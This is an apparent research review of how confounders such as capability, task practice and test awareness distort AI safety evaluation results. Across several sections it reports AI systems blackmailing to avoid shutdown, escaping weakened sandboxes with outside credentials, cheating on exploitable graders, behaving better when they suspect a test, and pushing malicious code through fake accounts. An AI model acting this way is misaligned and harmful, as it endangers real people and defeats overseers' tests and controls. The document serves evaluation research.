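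A model can also score as safe on a benchmark because it is unable to complete the harmful task. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on this measure and one of the weakest on GPQA. Adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores may not fully correct this, because those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning but not tool use.

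After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers still differed considerably in safety. Differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in rank for blackmail and leaks, and more than half for jailbreaks. Alignment methods could explain these differences, but so could training data, safety filters or anything else that a developer's models share.

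### Equal training before testing

A different approach changes the models instead of the scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models. The researchers suspected that developers had begun to include more material resembling the tests in their training data. This differs from contamination, because a model can be trained on multiple-choice questions without seeing any from MMLU.

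To equalize this practice, they fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared on both benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21 places. Experiments on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models gave similar results.

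The researchers checked the explanation by changing the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no advantage in the usual format, where the model scores each possible answer separately. They had a large advantage when the questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, but giving the models equal training removed it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, 1,464 combinations in all. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. After fine-tuning, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which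 of two models was better 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that the closer agreement does not simply reflect fine-tuning erasing real differences between models. Base models that predicted ordinary text better before any fine-tuning also tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterwards (τ = 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, so the evidence is weaker for the models that alignment research compares.

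Equal training also has theoretical support. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, equal training gives developers a stable best strategy and ranks their models by underlying quality.

### When equal training erases the method

Giving all models the same task training before comparing them removes the effect of earlier training on similar tasks. This is useful for comparing base models, but an alignment method may itself consist of such training. To validate their procedure, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained some older models on task data, which gave them a large lead over models without that training. The lead vanished after both groups were trained on the task. If the first round of training had been the alignment method under study, the adjustment would have hidden a real improvement.

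Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave reasoning models the same additional training. Each model had one round of reinforcement learning on a single labelled problem and another on the test questions without their answers, in which it was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the additional training, this gap almost disappeared, although a version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers kept its lead.

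When the researchers trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, models scored nearly as well on the unseen problems, which suggests that training on the test questions does not explain the base model's improvement. Their procedure was also more stable than supervised fine-tuning, where the choice of training data changed one model's accuracy by more than 16%.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning, but their results also allow a less critical reading. Their adjustment trains the base model with GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning that produced several of the fine-tuned models, so the control received a version of the treatment. The gap's disappearance shows that a short round of training can bring the base model to a similar level, but the original methods may still have had an effect.

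This problem is worse for safety. If a method teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and testers then train every model on examples of refusals, all of them may refuse, hiding the method's advantage even if it worked perfectly. Training on unrelated tasks could instead weaken the refusals. Users also get the model as released, whereas equal training measures what Zhang and colleagues call its "potential". They recommend using equal training alongside ordinary testing.

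In alignment research, equal training works better when researchers apply it to the starting checkpoints, before the alignment method. If two base models differ mainly in how much they have practiced an answer format, giving both the same practice can reduce that difference without affecting what they later learn from the alignment method. Researchers must then rerun the alignment training, which requires open weights and enough compute. For finished models, testing before and after equal training is more informative than either test alone. A lead that remains after equal training, like that of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, is unlikely to come from task practice.

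## Safety-training results reported by AI companies

AI companies have the weights of their own models, so unlike outside researchers, they could compare alignment methods from one starting checkpoint. But the safety results they publish with a new model mostly compare it with an older one that differs in its base model, data and alignment methods. A few company papers also report experiments that start every method from the same checkpoint, which makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the method.

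### One model generation against the next

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks a model can reach. According to Help Net Security's article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

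This is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 will exploit a leaky sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 in set-ups that resemble the test, but much weaker evidence about the effect of any single training technique. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision over a version 5.1, so the fall from 39% covers at least two rounds of changes. The independent evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the new model's training summary and earlier ones, so the public description of the training does not help narrow down the cause.

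Greater capability could have raised or lowered the escape rate. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, warn that more capable models are better at finding ways out. A more capable model may also finish its task without outside help, and so have less reason to leave the sandbox. Even a regression on capability would not show which technique caused the change.

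The result also depends on what the testers count. Siren, Anthropic's own test of this kind, gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani measure reaching outside separately from what the model does once it is there. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehave far less often than earlier models did. If a report gave only one of these rates, the same model could look reckless or well behaved, depending on which rate it was.

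Changes at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Use of outside credentials or files fell by 92% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. The two percentages measure different behaviours, but instructions and tools can have a very large effect without retraining, so testers need to hold them fixed when they compare models.

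Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so comparing them holds the weights fixed. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A difference between their results on the same test would measure the effect of those safeguards, not of safety training, which both share.

### Safe-completions: one method, two comparisons

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested an OpenAI training method with both a controlled experiment and a comparison of two released models. The paper therefore shows how much the results of a comparison between model generations can differ from those of a controlled one.

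The method builds on deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024. OpenAI used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. Researchers add the rules to a prompt, have a reasoning model answer it, and use a judge to discard unsafe answers. They then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

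In that earlier method the model decided whether to comply or refuse. The decision could depend heavily on wording. For example, o3 answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when a more openly worded prompt asked for the same information. Safe-completion training adds a middle option, general guidance without the dangerous details. It also changes the reward in reinforcement learning to

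$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ how well it keeps to the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$ earns 0.1. If the model also suggests a safe alternative and $h$ rises to 0.6, the reward rises to 0.6.

For the controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models in the style of o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. The architecture, the pretraining data, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training were the same. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completions but also a different architecture, different data and greater overall capability. These are the results side by side:

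| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal → safe-completion | Released models: o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| How often people found each model's answer more helpful | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |
| Fall in answers that people rated clearly unsafe | 33% | 50% |
| Safety on malicious prompts, automated grading | Similar | 10 points higher |
| Safety on biology prompts, automated grading | Similar | Substantially higher |

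The gain in helpfulness is 23 points in one column and 24 in the other, which is strong evidence that safe-completion training makes answers more helpful. The gain in safety is 3 points in the controlled comparison and 5 points between the released models. With 2,000 prompts, each gain has a standard error of roughly 1 point, so the difference between 3 and 5 could be due to chance.

On malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 10 points under automated grading, but the controlled pair scored about the same, and its safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests concerning wrongdoing. This evidence doesn't justify crediting the method with the 10 points, because something else in GPT-5 may have produced them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe-completions suit stronger models especially well. If so, the method did contribute, but only in combination with a better base.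 A refusal-trained version of GPT-5 would separate these explanations, but only OpenAI could make one.

In the controlled comparison, both the fine-tuning examples and the reward differed between the two models, so the result shows only their combined effect. The comparison also included only one pair of models, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with the training seed.

The automated helpfulness score favours the new method partly because of how it is defined. A hard refusal gets the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, and an answer that adds safety education gets 2, so a model that has learned to add something useful scores higher on prompts where the other model only refuses. The score also excludes unsafe answers, so the two models' averages can cover different prompts.

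The human ratings help check for these problems and for the biases of AI judges. Reviewers saw the two answers in random order, without the models' names, and judged safety without using OpenAI's policy. The last point matters because OpenAI had rewritten its policy on wrongdoing to allow general information that it used to refuse.

### Training variants from one Claude model

Anthropic's clearest published evidence about its own methods comes from older models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied "agentic misalignment", in which a model acting on its own in a fictional dilemma takes a harmful step, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Both Claude models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test for this behavior, so their pretraining data could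 not have included material about it.

The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured the average rate of misconduct across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with answers that avoid misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
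| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers produced the ethical reasoning by adding instructions when the model wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training. Every answer in the second and third rows avoids misconduct, so the drop from 15% to 3% comes from differences in the reasoning they contain. The number of examples doesn't explain the drop, because results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements.

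Most of the improvement in the last row came from rewriting the answers, not from the new type of prompt. To make the advice data, Claude wrote and revised the prompts, drafted answers, and then rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. The trained model misbehaved 2% of the time without the prompt revision, which is within the margin of error of the full version, and 19% of the time without the answer rewriting. Advice prompts with unrevised answers therefore accounted for only about 3 of the 21 points by which the rate fell. If researchers had tested only the finished dataset, they could easily have credited the choice of prompts.

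Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chat training. With a large enough set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This 46-point drop is larger than the 21-point drop from the advice data, but the advice data had the larger relative effect, cutting the rate by a factor of about 20 compared with about 3 for the documents. The two experiments started from different checkpoints and used different tests, so these results don't show which method would do better from the same starting point.

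In the experiment with stories alone, the baseline skipped the document stage, so it also had less training. Running that stage on the same amount of unrelated fiction would provide a control, like the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, and show how much of the gain depends on what the stories are about. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

A gain at this stage might still disappear in later training. To check, the researchers took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The advantage from the documents lasted through this training, which makes it more plausible that the method helps finished products, since these go through far more training than the models in most experiments.

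They also varied the reinforcement learning. Starting from one checkpoint, they kept the users' messages unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied background instructions. The model's behaviour in the test dilemmas then improved slightly but significantly faster. Because the tools and the instructions changed together, the experiment does not show which one helped.

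### Gains on one test and on separate audits

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit, ahead of the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, although the two did equally well on the dilemma test. Both started from Sonnet 4, so a stronger base model can't explain the difference.

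Two Claude models can have similar scores for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic dilemmas, while Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same kind of test without that data. The test still sampled unfamiliar situations for Opus 4.5, but for Sonnet 4.5 it had become closer to a check that the model had learned its training material. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This fits the experiments, but a comparison between two products can't confirm the cause by itself.

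It is uncertain how much the techniques in these experiments affected later Claude models. According to the paper, its findings led to most of the changes to safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but there were also more routine improvements to data, training environments and rewards. When the paper was written, Anthropic had applied the techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. If it continued to do so, it used them on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so their use alone can't explain why one model used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios and the other in 3.1%.

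The experiments cover only small and medium-sized models from one family. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also warn that another company's base models might respond differently, which would be a method-by-base interaction.

### When a model recognizes a test

Safety tests have a confounder that matters less in mathematics. A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that thinks its actions are real, and training can change how often it has that suspicion. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, $r_t$ its rate of misconduct in those runs and $r_u$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

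$$R = a\,r_t + (1-a)\,r_u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't. If training raises the share of test runs in which it suspects a test from 30% to 90%, its measured rate of misbehavior falls from 29.5% to 8.5%. In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, it would still misbehave nearly 40% of the time. Comparing methods from the same starting checkpoint does not remove this problem, because the method being studied may itself have made the model more likely to suspect a test.

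Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This Chinese news report covers findings from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published on December 2.

Anthropic's own figures are much lower because its researchers counted only audit transcripts in which a belief about being tested appeared to influence the model's choice, using tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on the thought.

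These figures allow a rough check on the sandbox results. If Mythos 5 was as aware of tests as Opus 5, awareness rose by 11 points between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. In the formula, an 11-point rise in $a$ alone can lower $R$ by at most 11 points, but $R$ fell by 36. This calculation assumes that awareness was the same in the audits as in the sandbox test, and that both Mythos models responded the same way when they suspected a test.

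The second assumption may well be false. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| | Without the line | With the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% cheated | 53% cheated | −4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% cheated | 7% cheated | −27 |
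| Fable 5.2's improvement | 23 points | 46 points | |

Adding a line that tells both models about the test doubles the newer model's apparent improvement. Without the line, Fable 5.2 still cheats less than the older model, so test awareness may not explain the whole gain, although Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test anyway. The line could also have worked as a warning to behave well. The findings, which peralice calls tentative, come from a quick experiment on a single task that peralice chose because it seemed the most revealing.

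Results were similar on a wider benchmark, where Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had an exploitable grader and had not been designed as a trap. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The improvement may therefore be largest in the kinds of scenario that testers build.

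### Attempts to control for test awareness

Awareness does not always improve behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the 43 runs.

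Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that excuses an attack in this way may behave worse when it suspects a test, which would make $r_t$ higher than $r_u$. A test could then overstate how often the model would attack people it believed to be real.

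The investigators tried to control the model's belief by telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower its rate of attack, according to AISI. That result is hard to interpret because the model may not have believed the statement, so the investigators also asked it separately about the situation. It frequently attacked even when it answered that an attack would harm real people. The belief that nothing was real therefore does not fully explain the attacks, and perhaps in some cases it was an excuse.

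In the same replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Training and test awareness changed together, so the attack rates alone can't separate their effects.

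Dropping every run in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem, because models can suspect a test without writing it down. The remaining runs would also come from different scenarios for each model, since only the most realistic scenarios would remain for the model that is better at spotting tests. Reading internal states catches some unspoken suspicion, but counting suspicious runs does not establish what the model would have done otherwise. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is that it gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of suspicion's effect on behavior.

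Varying the cue, as peralice did, comes closer to such an estimate. Doing this with two checkpoints, from before and after one safety method, would show whether the method lowers misconduct when nothing points to a test, or mainly when something does. The cue has to be believable, which AISI had difficulty achieving in its attempt.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is less informative, since a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. Mythos 5's 39% is therefore concerning whatever the model believed at the time, while Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is reassuring only to the extent that the model would act the same way if it did not suspect a test.
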